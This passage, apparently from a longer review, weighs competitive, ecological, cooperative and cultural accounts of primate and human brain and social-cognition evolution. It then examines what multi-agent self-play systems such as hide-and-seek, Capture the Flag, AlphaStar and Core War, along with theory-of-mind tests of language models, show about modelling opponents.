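Even an undisputed correlation between group size and brain size would not show that living in larger groups caused brains to grow. In *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (2025), González-Forero and Gómez-Robles list several other possibilities. Brains may have grown for some other reason and then allowed animals to live in larger groups. The two may be connected in a way that involves no selection, or the correlation may be spurious. Food can also affect both brain size and group size. Geladas, monkeys of the Ethiopian highlands, live in very large groups and have small brains for their group size. They eat grass, which is plentiful but poor in nutrients. Large-brained animals need richer food, and where such food is scarce they may have to live in smaller groups.

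The human brain has tripled in size since the australopithecines, and this happened in only one lineage, so whatever enlarged the brains of monkeys need not have enlarged ours. TheScienceBreaker's *Food for thought recipe for bigger brains* presents the ecological case for humans. Our ancestors ate more and more meat and seafood, and hunting and cooking took tools and planning. Selection may have favoured technical intelligence first, with complex social skills building on it later. *Collective action and the collaborative brain* (2015), however, calls the evidence for ecology in human brain evolution relatively weak. Harsh, variable climates and parasites were both associated with larger skulls, but mattered much less than population density.

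In *Sizing up human brain evolution*, McElreath (2018) compares the usual method of studying brain evolution to studying racing cars by correlating engine size with the mass and shape of the car. A designer would do better to start from physics and work out which combinations perform well. The paper is a commentary on an attempt to take the second approach to the human brain.

### A model of the brain's energy budget

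That attempt was by González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*. They modelled a population of females, each of whom divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body as she grows. The brain uses a lot of energy, but it lets her learn and remember skills, and those skills bring in more energy. She uses them on four types of challenge:

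- **Ecological:** she works alone against nature, for example by foraging.
- **Cooperative:** she and a partner of the same age work together against nature.
- **Competition between individuals:** she uses her skills against those of one peer.
- **Competition between groups:** she and a partner use their skills against another pair.

González-Forero and Gardner took the energy demands of the tissues mainly from published measurements. They searched possible mixtures of challenges, let the pattern of growth evolve under each one, and compared the resulting adult brains and bodies with those of six species of *Homo*. The mixture that best matched *Homo sapiens* had about 60% ecological challenges, 30% cooperative challenges, 10% competition between groups, and almost no competition between individuals.

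These percentages are shares of the challenges a female faces, not shares of brain growth. Cooperation makes brains smaller in the model, because a female with a skilled partner can rely on the partner's brain and grow a smaller one herself. Ecological challenges enlarge the brain, and the cooperative share keeps it from growing past human size.

Competition between individuals fails for a reason that is a direct problem for Humphrey's ratchet. A female who gets better at outwitting her peers gains little extra energy because they are getting better too, whereas nuts do not get harder to crack as her skill improves. In some versions of the model, competition did enlarge the brain, but bodies were smaller than human ones. With more competition, energy became so hard to obtain that females evolved to stop investing in growth and to reproduce early. Arms races between groups could also begin,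 but brain size then cycled or collapsed.

Gavrilets and Vose got the opposite result from competition, probably because their males compete for mates. Some males will father the next generation however skilled they all become, so being slightly better than the others always helps. In González-Forero and Gardner's model, females compete for energy, and a large brain needs a certain amount of energy however well the neighbours are doing. Their model has no males and no competition for mates, so it does not test the process that drove Gavrilets and Vose's simulation.

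The model does not test mind-reading either. It treats skill as a single quantity, and a female outwits a peer by having more of it. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, concedes that the model leaves out manipulating information and managing relationships, but adds that it produces human-sized brains without them. The percentages also come from fitting the model, and González-Forero and Gómez-Robles know of no data on how early humans divided their time that could confirm them. When they followed the model's path through evolution, the final sizes for *Homo habilis* were right, but brain size had swung between 400 grams and almost 1,000 grams along the way, which they consider unrealistic.

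In the 2024 version of the model, selection favoured more ovarian follicles, which determine fertility, and not larger brains. Brains grew as a by-product, because the genetic variants that increased the number of follicles late in development also produced larger brains. This result follows partly from the model's assumptions that every female has the same chance of surviving and that her fertility depends only on her follicles, so a larger brain cannot directly help her to survive or reproduce.

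The model may still leave a role for social life. In the model, human-sized brains evolved only if a female who already knew a lot could still get noticeably more energy by learning more. A lone forager might soon run out of useful things to discover. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could have removed this limit, because a young person can keep learning from what the whole population knows. The model does not represent culture, and McElreath calls the connection speculative. But if it is right, the question of whether the pressure was social has no simple answer, because large brains were useful for getting food, but people learned how to get it from one another.

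### Chimpanzees in competition

Experiments can separate competition from other kinds of social life, which studies of brain size cannot do. In *Chimpanzees are more skilful in competitive than in cooperative cognitive tasks* (2004), Brian Hare and Michael Tomasello gave chimpanzees a choice between containers, one of which held food. The chimpanzees made poor use of the hint when a helpful person pointed to the right container, but they chose it more often when a competitor reached for it.

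The two gestures look much alike, so the difference probably lies in what the chimpanzee has to understand. It can learn from a reaching rival just by seeing that the rival wants what is in the container, but to learn from pointing it has to understand that somebody wants to inform it, and others seldom show a chimpanzee where food is. Chimpanzees therefore seem to do some of their best social reasoning about competitors, as we would expect from the Machiavellian account.

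*Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (Martin, Bhui and colleagues, 2014) tested pairs of chimpanzees competing directly with each other. Each animal pressed left or right on a touch screen. One, the matcher, won food if they chose the same side, and the other, the mismatcher, won if they chose different sides. This is the hiding game again, with the matcher as the seeker and the mismatcher as the hider.

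The experimenters changed what the seeker could win on each side. Suppose a match on the left earns the seeker three pieces of food and a match on the right earns one. If the hider chooses each side half the time, the seeker should always go left. The hider can prevent this by going right three times in four. The seeker then averages 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 pieces on the left and 1 × 0.75 = 0.75 on the right, and has no reason to prefer either. At equilibrium, the hider therefore has to change its choices even though its own payoffs are the same as before, and the seeker should keep choosing each side half the time.

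The chimpanzees played very close to the equilibrium. In the three games, hiders at equilibrium would choose right 50%, 75% and 80% of the time, and the chimpanzee hiders did so 50%, 73% and 79% of the time. The seekers chose right about half the time in each game. Martin and colleagues also gave the third game to two groups of people, one in Japan and one in Bossou, Guinea, without telling them their opponents' payoffs. The people's choices differed from the equilibrium by about 13 percentage points on average, compared with 2 for the chimpanzees. The gap remained when only the first 400 rounds were compared.

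Martin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two species learn. The chimpanzees adjusted more than the people did to their opponents' recent choices and to changes in the rewards. The statistical evidence for faster learning is modest (P = 0.04) and excludes a quarter of the chimpanzee sessions, in which an animal pressed one side almost all the time. The groups also differed in other ways. The chimpanzees played in mother-offspring pairs and had long experience with touch screens, while the people played against strangers.

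The result is impressive, but it is not evidence of theory of mind. The learning model that Martin and colleagues used only keeps a running estimate of what the opponent tends to choose, much like the 0-ToM player in the simulations by Devaine and colleagues. The hiding game also showed that a player can perform close to equilibrium without understanding the opponent. People may have done worse because they looked for patterns and intentions that were not there, or because they had less practice. The scores are consistent with either explanation.

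*Reading wild minds* looked more directly for signs of theory of mind. In the study, 39 primates played against computer-generated opponents of varying sophistication. Whether an animal's choices were compatible with theory of mind depended mainly on the brain volume of its species, and much less on group size. This fits the idea that theory of mind comes from general cognitive capacity, and gives little support to the idea that larger groups select for it.

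Martin and colleagues offer an explanation for the human scores that, if correct, weakens the Machiavellian account of our species. Chimpanzees compete for rank all their lives, and their young practise by wrestling and chasing. Human children move from playing alone or side by side to playing together between the ages of two and four, just as they are learning to speak. According to Tetsuro Matsuzawa's "cognitive tradeoff hypothesis", our ancestors lost some skill at perceiving and remembering patterns as their brains made room for language. A young chimpanzee called Ayumu could glance at nine scattered numerals and touch them in order with over 80% accuracy after white squares had hidden all but the first. Trained people can match chimpanzees on an easier version of the task, so the evidence for a loss is not strong. Whether or not there was a loss, chimpanzees compete a great deal and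 did not evolve human social cognition, so rivalry alone was not enough to produce it.

### What children do that apes do not

Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same broad set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on problems about space, quantities and cause and effect. On social problems, such as copying a solution, using a gesture to find a reward or working out what somebody was trying to do, the children did far better than either ape species. If the children simply had more general intelligence, they should have been ahead on both kinds of problem.

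Herrmann and colleagues took this as support for a cultural account, in which humans evolved early social skills for learning from their group. A weakness of the comparison is that humans ran the tests, so the apes had to interpret another species. The tests also used helpful partners instead of rivals, which Hare and Tomasello's results suggest puts chimpanzees at a disadvantage. The children's lead shows that they are better at learning from and communicating with a cooperative adult, but not that they would be equally far ahead in a contest.

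In *Cooperation and human cognition*, Henrike Moll and Michael Tomasello (2007) argue that competition played a large part in the evolution of primate cognition generally, but that the skills peculiar to humans came from cooperation. Two people who carry a log together need a shared goal, and each needs to know what the other will do. They also need joint attention, in which both look at the same thing and each knows that the other is looking at it too. A chimpanzee can follow a rival's gaze to food, but that only requires it to notice where the rival is looking. The cooperative account also explains why pointing comes so easily to children, since partners with a common goal have good reason to inform each other. *Children, but Not Chimpanzees, Prefer to Collaborate* (Yvonne Rekers and colleagues, 2011) reports a difference in motivation as well.

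Cooperation shrinks the brain in González-Forero and Gardner's model, but they do not think this counts against this account. In their best match, 40% of challenges involve working with a partner, either against nature or against another pair. They suggest that this could have shaped human cognition towards cooperation even if it did not enlarge the brain. The brain's size and how people use it may have different explanations.

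Andrew Whiten, co-editor of *Machiavellian Intelligence*, proposed in 1999 that people have a "deep social mind", meaning that they read other people's minds and also let other people read theirs. An ape that competes for food or mates gains by working out what its rivals intend, but it has little reason to reveal its own intentions. The clearest physical evidence is the white of the human eye, which surrounds a darker iris and makes it easy for other people to see where somebody is looking. The eyes of most adult chimpanzees and gorillas are dark all over, though biologists have disputed how well this conceals their gaze.

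In the hiding game, a hider whose eyes gave away the location of the food would lose every round, so selection in a purely zero-sum contest would favour eyes that are hard to read. Competition alone therefore can't easily explain eyes that show where an animal is looking. Such eyes make sense if our ancestors gained more by coordinating with companions than they lost to rivals who could see the same signal. Whiten's proposal is still compatible with Machiavellian behaviour, because people can lie and look away.

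The cultural account attributes the benefit to what people learn from one another. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) modelled brains as a way to store and manage useful knowledge that an animal discovers alone or learns from others. A larger group may hold more knowledge worth copying, so brain size and group size can rise together without any need to outwit companions. This is a third possible explanation for Dunbar's correlation. It also fits the evidence that diet matters, since much of what young foragers learn from others is how to find and prepare food.

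### Which abilities each account explains

The ecological account may explain why our ancestors could sustain and use such large brains, but it doesn't explain social cognition in particular. The other three accounts explain some abilities better than they explain others.

| Ability | Competition | Cooperation | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | A direct benefit: the deceiver gains what the rival loses | Mostly a threat that partners have to guard against | A reason to be careful about whom to believe |
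| Teaching | Hard to explain, except towards relatives and allies | Worthwhile if a skilled partner helps the teacher too | Central, because it spreads knowledge quickly |
| Shared attention | Explains following a gaze, but not inviting others to follow one's own | Central, because partners need to coordinate | Helps a learner see what a teacher means |
| Reputation | Helps an animal choose allies and spot easy victims | Decides who gets chosen as a partner | Shows learners whom to copy |

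The row on reputation shows why the accounts are hard to separate. A reputation for honesty brings a person partners, so it is part of cooperation. But people also compete for the best partners, and someone who can fake honesty gains at others' expense. Cooperation thus creates new opportunities for deception, and defenders of the Machiavellian account can reasonably count these as part of their subject, since the account covers friendship as well as rivalry. There is much less support for the narrower claim that outwitting opponents produced what is distinctive about human social cognition. Deception fits that claim well, but teaching and shared attention do not, and children are far better than chimpanzees at learning from adults and communicating with them.

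Better experiments could test this narrower claim by giving children and chimpanzees the same problem in a cooperative and a competitive form, with partners of their own species in both. Children should keep their lead in the competitive form if rivalry shaped human mind-reading, but the lead should shrink or disappear if cooperation shaped it. Martin and colleagues make a related prediction that people will outperform other species in games that require coordination, particularly where they can talk. In their own experiment, players could not talk and gained nothing from working together.

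Settling the dispute over brain size requires different data, and McElreath notes that few measurements exist of how fast people's skills grow with age. If foragers keep improving for many years, mainly by learning from others, that would support the cultural reading of González-Forero and Gardner's result. Evidence from other cooperative species is mixed. Birds and mammals that breed cooperatively tend to have smaller brains, and among mole rats the most cooperative species, the naked mole rat, has the smallest brain for its body. Yet in mammals generally, species in which others help the mother raise her young tend to have larger brains. González-Forero and Gardner attribute the difference to who receives the help, since help for the young ends when they grow up, whereas an adult can keep relying on a skilled partner's brain.

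Researchers can also now compare many versions of the energy model because, according to González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, a run that used to take three or four days now takes three or four minutes. They could test the Machiavellian and cultural accounts against the same fossil and growth data by building one version with males who compete for mates and another in which the young learn from the whole group.

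## What has self-play in simulated worlds produced?

Claim 3, that training AI agents against one another can recreate the pressure, is easier to test than claims about our ancestors. Researchers can make programs compete for millions of games and examine what they learn, whereas biologists cannot rerun human evolution with less rivalry. DeepMind and OpenAI made several large attempts in 2018 and 2019, in simulated worlds where agents captured flags, moved boxes or commanded armies.

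### How opponents replace a curriculum

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, a 2019 paper by Leibo, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind, begins with a game in which one player places black stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns the game into Go, which has occupied people for millennia. Leibo and colleagues thought that much AI research had the same limitation as the one-player game, because a program becomes only as clever as its tasks require. Researchers therefore had to keep building new tasks by hand, a bottleneck the paper calls the "problem problem".

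In an autocurriculum, agents that learn together set tasks for one another. In the hiding game, when the seeker learns that the hider favours the left, the hider has a reason to switch to the right, which gives the seeker a new problem. Neither agent has to seek novelty. Each does whatever currently works best, and meets new situations when the other adapts and that behaviour stops working. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation", and cite Humphrey's 1976 essay as a theory of human intelligence with the same structure.

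Leibo and colleagues doubt that this kind of competition is enough. Our hider and seeker could alternate between left and right forever, solving the same two problems. They suggest that people, unlike other animals, escaped such cycles because human culture preserves solutions for an unusually long time, so new ones can build on them. They also expect cooperation to create problems. If a village punishes people who overfish, each villager would rather leave the punishing to somebody else, and if the village appoints guards, somebody has to watch them.

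Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues extended the argument in 2024, proposing that the obstacle to progress in AI is shifting from absorbing data to generating new data. An algorithm trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped to start quantum physics, could not have predicted its result. Interacting agents keep producing new data for each other, but the researchers expect little from competition between strangers alone. They have more hope for groups whose members know one another as individuals, and for groups that come to act as units, as cells did when they formed bodies. They say existing multi-agent algorithms still don't produce a series of innovations in which each makes the next possible.

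### Winning, reacting and modelling

An autocurriculum may produce a program that is skilled at the game and nothing more, like the hider who chooses at random and breaks even against everyone. The program's behaviour may also depend on its opponent, as a raven hides food faster when a rival is in view. Or the program may choose its moves using an internal model of the opponent. Claim 3 depends on finding this third result.

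Over millions of games, a training algorithm can adapt an agent to the opponents it meets, but the finished agent may not adapt to each new opponent. If it treats them all alike, it has something closer to an inborn habit than to an understanding of rivals.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which one to three hiders and one to three seekers shared a simulated arena with randomly placed walls, three to nine movable boxes and two movable ramps. Agents could move around, grab objects, and lock them so that the other team could not move them. An agent saw others only when they were in front of it and nothing blocked its view. Each game lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 40% of them, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

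After that, each hider received a reward of 1 at every step when all the hiders were out of sight, and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Apart from a penalty for straying too far from the arena, the contest between the teams was therefore zero-sum, while teammates shared the same reward. Nobody rewarded the agents for touching a box or a ramp. Six strategies nevertheless appeared, in this order:

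1. **Chasing:** the seekers chased and the hiders ran away.
2. **Forts:** after about 25 million games, the hiders pushed boxes together or against walls and locked them to make a shelter.
3. **Ramps:** some 75 million games later, the seekers learned to bring a ramp and jump into the shelter.
4. **Ramp defence:** after another 10 million games, the hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there.
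5. **Box surfing:** after about 380 million games in total, the seekers took a box to a locked ramp, climbed from the ramp onto the box, and rode it to the shelter. The simulation allowed this because agents could push themselves along without touching the ground.
6. **Surf defence:** the hiders locked all the boxes before building their shelter.

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the final strategy, so the autocurriculum produced problems that its designers had not anticipated. By their more exact count, the standard agents needed 132 million games, or 34 hours on OpenAI's computing system, to reach ramp defence. Agents that learned from much smaller batches of experience never reached it, and fewer strategies appeared when the arena varied less from game to game. But competition directed the agents towards useful behaviour. When Baker and colleagues rewarded agents for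 reaching unfamiliar situations instead of for competing, agents that took account of everything in the arena moved the boxes far less.

Baker and colleagues then gave the trained agents five new tasks with the same kinds of objects, and compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents trained by curiosity. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better at three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking boxes in an order they had to discover, and placing boxes on marked spots. They did slightly worse than the curiosity-trained agents at counting boxes that had disappeared behind a wall. They also learned to build a shelter around a cylinder a little more slowly than agents that started from scratch, although hiders had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled to reuse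 separately. None of the five tasks included another agent, so the tests could not have detected better social cognition.

The strategies are weak evidence of social cognition. In surf defence, the hiders lock the boxes during the preparation phase, while the seekers are standing still, so they cannot be responding to anything those particular seekers have done. Training produced this precaution against seekers in general because earlier hiders lost without it. Chasing depends on where the hider goes, but a seeker can follow a visible hider without predicting anything.

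### Capture the Flag

A year earlier, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained DeepMind agents on a version of the video game Quake III Arena (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). Two teams of two each tried to carry the other's flag back to their own base, and players could tag opponents to send them back to base. Agents saw only what a human player would see on the screen, at lower resolution. Each game lasted five minutes and took place on a randomly generated map.

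The agents learned nothing when winning was their only reward, because that reward came after thousands of actions. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent its own rewards for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. From time to time, a weak agent copied the settings of a stronger one, with occasional random changes to the rewards. Selection thus acted on what the agents found rewarding, much as natural selection acts on an animal's innate drives, and the agents learned how to behave from those rewards.

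The 30 agents trained together for about 450,000 games. Each played with and against others of similar skill, which kept the results uncertain enough to learn from. Training with varied partners and opponents was also more stable than having an agent play against a single copy of itself. In a tournament with 40 people, the agents won more often than strong human players, and a pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of people. The agents benefited from faster reactions, trying to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for people. They also hit their target 80% of the time, compared with 48% for people, but they still won more often than people when the experimenters reduced their accuracy to a human level.

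Jaderberg and colleagues also studied the agents' internal activity using probes, which are simple classifiers used to detect a given fact from that activity. They tested 200 yes-or-no facts, including whether the agent had the flag, whether it had seen its teammate recently, and whether it would soon be in the opponents' base. The agents kept track of many of these facts, and one artificial neuron was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag. Any model of an opponent would need this kind of memory, and representing what will soon happen is close to predicting it. But the analysis covered the state of the game, and did not test whether the agents represented what a particular opponent knew, wanted or usually did.

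The clearest opponent modelling in the study came from two professional games testers, who played as a team against a fixed pair of agents on one complicated map. They studied and mapped the agents' preferred routes, and talked to each other during play. After six hours they could win consistently by avoiding those routes. The agents, which were no longer learning, had not worked out how the testers played and could not counter them. But the agents played very well on unfamiliar maps, and when the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of the time.

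### Why AlphaStar needed a league

An agent that trains against its latest copy can cycle through the same strategies. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an account of its program for the strategy game StarCraft II, explains this with rock, paper, scissors. An agent that favours rock trains a successor that plays paper, which trains one that plays scissors, which loses to rock. Each agent beats the one before, so training appears to make progress, but the latest has forgotten how to beat an earlier one. StarCraft has the same problem on a larger scale because players build armies from units that each beat some types and lose to others.

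The usual remedy for this cycling is to train against an even mixture of all past versions, so an agent that switches to paper still has to face versions that play scissors. In a two-player zero-sum game, this mixture converges on an equilibrium, where modelling the opponent gives no advantage. DeepMind found that this method did not produce strong StarCraft players, because the agents concentrated on strategies that were easy to improve and abandoned others that needed more practice.

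*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes the league that solved the problem. Its three main agents tried to beat every opponent, and played more often against those they found hardest to beat. Three "main exploiters" played only against the current main agents, to find their flaws, and six "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. The exploiters did not have to be good all-round players, and the researchers reset them periodically so that they would find new weaknesses. Training lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 saved players. Vinyals told the games website Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar's habit of using a single unit to plug the gap in a defensive wall was due particularly to the exploiters.

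Smaller experiments showed what each part contributed. Main agents alone reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning about 84% of games against the main agents alone. Simple self-play reached 1,519, almost as high as the main agents' mixture of opponents, but its agents forgot more of how to beat earlier versions of themselves. Their lowest win rate against any past version averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the methods that kept older opponents.

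The full AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. It began by imitating recorded human games, which made it better than 84% of players before the league started. In one of the smaller experiments, an agent trained without any human data scored 149, while the game's built-in "very easy" program scored 418. Competition greatly improved the strategies AlphaStar learned from people, but in this test it was not a substitute for them.

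The training also used information that a rival would keep hidden. A separate network estimated how well each game was going, using data from the opponent's side as well. Without that data, the average win rate in a smaller test fell from 82% to 22%. OpenAI's hide-and-seek training used a similar network with information about the whole arena. Both networks helped the agents only during training, but a monkey learning to deal with its rivals never gets such help.

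An agent trained in a varied league could learn to identify the kind of opponent it faces, or to use one strategy that does well against all of them. AlphaStar could have earned its ranking either way. It played anonymously against changing opponents, and Vinyals and colleagues note that such matches do not directly measure how far somebody could exploit it in repeated play. DeepMind quoted the professional player Grzegorz Komincz as saying he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

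### Programs that fight in Core War

Researchers have since applied self-play well beyond video games. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) cites examples including training in which one agent designs the environment for another (2020) and self-driving policies learned by self-play (2025). It also cites work that trains language models through self-play, or combines self-play with a language model to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. In 2025, Aaron Dharna and colleagues instead had language models write the players for games such as a two-dimensional chase.

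Kumar and colleagues, at MIT and the company Sakana AI, used this approach to study an arms race in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Two or more short programs, called warriors, share the memory of a simulated computer, which typically has 8,000 cells. A warrior crashes if it tries to execute an instruction that an opponent planted in its path, and the last one running wins. Some warriors scatter such instructions through memory, some copy themselves to many places, and others scan for opponents before attacking.

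A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, supplied the mutations. It received a short manual and a warrior, and had to make changes that might improve the warrior. The simulation then tested the result in battle. Two warriors split the points for each step equally while both are running. Once one crashes, the other gets all the points for each remaining step. A warrior can therefore do well by destroying its opponent quickly or by being very hard to destroy.

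In one experiment, Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the evolved warriors defeated or drew with 96% of the human ones, but the average evolved warrior did so against only 28%, because it had specialised in its training opponent. In another experiment, each new warrior had to beat the earlier champions of its line. The warriors steadily improved against human designs they had not trained against, and one defeated 80% of them. Keeping ten past champions as opponents instead of one reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77%, which fits what DeepMind had found with StarCraft.

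Warriors from separate runs came to behave more alike, although their code remained as varied as before. The trend was weak, and showed up only when Kumar and colleagues combined 96 runs. It may partly reflect what makes a warrior hard to kill. Warriors that started many parallel processes tended to do best, because an opponent has to stop every one of them. This works against almost any opponent, so a warrior needs no information about the one it is fighting. Choosing at random is likewise a defence in the hiding game.

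Even the specialists may have had no model of the opponents they beat. Selection had matched their code to one opponent, as it matches a stick insect's shape to the eyesight of birds, although the insect knows nothing about birds. A scanning warrior does react to its opponent, since it attacks where it finds one, but it can locate an opponent without estimating what that opponent will do. The claim that an arms race by itself produces social cognition is therefore too broad, because competitors can become more robust without representing another mind.

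Core War warriors have no beliefs or desires to read, so the experiment cannot show what an arms race would do among agents that have them. The race was also one-sided, because each new warrior learned to beat old champions that did not change, whereas Humphrey's monkeys react to one another. An arms race might still favour mind-reading where opponents react to one another and have no easier all-purpose defence.

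### Which findings the researchers tested

All four projects measured success in competition far more thoroughly than they measured what the agents represented about their opponents.

| System | Skill at the game | Behaviour that depends on the opponent | Internal model of the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek | Seen in the succession of strategies, without outside opponents | Strategies changed over training; no controlled test of adjustment within a game | Not tested in the main analyses |
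| Capture the Flag | Tested against people and other programs | Agents reacted to players in view; no test of adjustment to one player's habits | Probes for the state of the game, not for an opponent's habits or beliefs |
| AlphaStar | Tested on the public game server | Tested for results against varied strategies, not for recognising them | Not tested in the main analyses |
| Core War | Tested against 317 human-written warriors | Scores compared across opponents, but not a warrior's actions | Not tested in the main analyses |

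The Core War study used a probe to predict, from a warrior's source code, how many human designs the warrior would beat or draw with. The probe explained about 46% of the variation in that score. This is some evidence about what makes code effective, but it doesn't show what a warrior represents.

Filling the last two columns would require a different experiment. Researchers could have a trained agent play two opponents with opposite habits, then bring both games to the same position and see whether the agent acts differently. If it does, they could use a probe to look for the opponent's habit in the agent's internal activity, and changing that activity should change the agent's next move. The Capture the Flag and StarCraft agents might pass such a test because they had memory and trained against many kinds of opponent, but a warrior that wins by running many processes at once probably wouldn't.

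## Do language models model other agents, and does self-play improve it?

The hide-and-seek agents began training with no information about other minds, so whatever they learned about opponents came from competing with them. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about other minds before it plays its first game.

### Learning about minds from text

In a short story, Maya puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room, and her brother moves them to a coat pocket while she is out. A language model has to predict the next word after "Maya comes back for the keys and opens the". A model that tracks only the keys will predict "pocket", while one that also tracks what Maya saw will predict "drawer". A human author would probably write "drawer", so pretraining pushes the model towards that prediction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers came to regard theory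 of mind in these systems as an emergent by-product of learning language and of fine-tuning for other tasks.

If this is right, AI systems can acquire social cognition without the evolutionary pressure that produced it, just as a pupil can learn calculus from a textbook without having Newton's reasons for inventing it. Claim 3 could still be true, because training agents against one another might also produce social cognition, but such training would be only one way to get it. The claim would also be harder to test, because a language model that predicts what its opponents will do after self-play may have been able to do so before.

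However, text is incomplete training for modelling other agents. Writers often tell the reader what a character thinks, whereas in life people have to work out what others think from their behaviour. A character also never changes plans because of what the reader has guessed. A model trained on text may therefore be better at using a stated belief than at inferring one from the moves of an opponent who is adapting to the model.

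In 2023 and 2024, researchers argued mainly about false-belief tests like Maya's story. Large models passed many of them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that critics replied that the tests might have been in the models' training data. It also reports that GPT-4 passed the original version of a second-order test but did not always pass reworded versions. Tomer Ullman showed that trivial changes to a story could make a model fail.

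Researchers have since found that a model may also correctly infer what a character believes but ignore that belief when predicting what the character will do. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva et al., 2026) trains models to write short if-then rules that connect what a character perceives to what the character does. On four sets of theory-of-mind questions, this worked better than prompting or supervised fine-tuning. The training used reinforcement learning but no opponent, so scores on such questions can improve without competition.

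### Coordinating on what a partner knows

Newer tests make the model act on what somebody else knows. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) gave two players a profession each and the same list of four words. The players had to choose the same word without communicating, and the instructions always told both of them whether each knew the other's profession. Suppose one is a baker, the other is a chemist, and the words are "bread", "molecule", "mixture" and "time". If each knows the other's profession, they should choose "mixture" because it suits both. If only the baker knows the other's profession, the chemist has no reason to think of baking, so both should choose "molecule". If neither knows, they should ignore their professions and choose "time", a common word unconnected to either.

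Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models by having each play 90 games with a copy of itself. Players choosing at random would both pick the expected word in one game out of sixteen. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so nearly every time, whether one or both players knew the other's profession. Most of the other models succeeded in 20–30% of games when only one player knew. The better-informed player usually caused the failure by choosing its own word or the shared one, as if its partner had the same information. When neither player knew, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. Most models succeeded in only 10–30% of these games with that prompt and almost never without it.

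The results suggest that some models can distinguish what they know from what a partner knows, but the evidence for a gap between frontier models and the rest comes mainly from one model. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios and judged all the players' reasoning, including its own. Two copies of a model share the same associations, so they can coordinate more easily with each other than with an unfamiliar partner.

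### Playing well without knowing the opponent

The hiding game allows a more exact test because researchers can program the opponent. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had language models play it against several kinds of program, including the 0-ToM, 1-ToM and 2-ToM players of Devaine and colleagues. Xie and colleagues could look up what each program believed about the model and how likely the program was to choose each side. This let them measure separately whether the model won, whether it predicted the opponent's next move, and whether it correctly identified what the opponent expected.

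Each match had 50 rounds, worth 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. A player who chose at random would average zero, yet many of the models did much worse. Against the 2-ToM program, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost 13.5 points a match as seeker and 14.4 as hider, winning only about 36% of rounds, because the program had found patterns in its play. Size did not help, since the 72-billion-parameter version did worse than the 3-billion-parameter one.

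Xie and colleagues then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on recorded games labelled with the right moves. Its score against the 2-ToM program rose to +2.3 as seeker and −1.2 as hider. Hiding at random would also give a score near zero, but the fine-tuned model still lost 14.7 points a match as hider against GPT-5.4, so it had not learned to play at random. It had not acquired an accurate model of its opponent either. When Xie and colleagues asked a similarly fine-tuned version for the probability of the opponent's next move, its average squared error was 0.131, compared with 0.052 for answering "50%" every time.

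GPT-5.4 was better at using an opponent's belief than at inferring it. Given only the history of a match, it estimated what the opponent expected with an average squared error of 0.027, about twice that of a constant 50% guess. It chose the best move in 67% of 54 decisions when it relied on its own estimates, and in 96% when Xie and colleagues supplied the opponent's true belief. This would be expected if the model had learned about beliefs mainly from text that states them, but the test does not prove that explanation. A simple rule such as "do the opposite of what he expects" would be enough to use the supplied belief.

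Asking models to reason about their opponent had mixed effects. When GPT-5.4 had to describe the opponent's strategy and predict its move before choosing, it gained 9 points a match as hider against the 2-ToM program but did not clearly improve as seeker. The same instruction lowered the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score by about 27 points as seeker and 32 as hider against a very simple program that keeps or changes its choice depending on the last result.

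All these opponents were programs. Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, asked how often researchers check a system's predictions against people. A social world model is the part of a system that predicts how somebody will respond to each move the system might make. For example, a negotiating assistant needs one to decide whether to offer a concession. Recorded negotiations are a poor test of such a model, because people may concede when they already expect a deal. The model can then learn that concessions come before agreement without learning whether they help bring it about.

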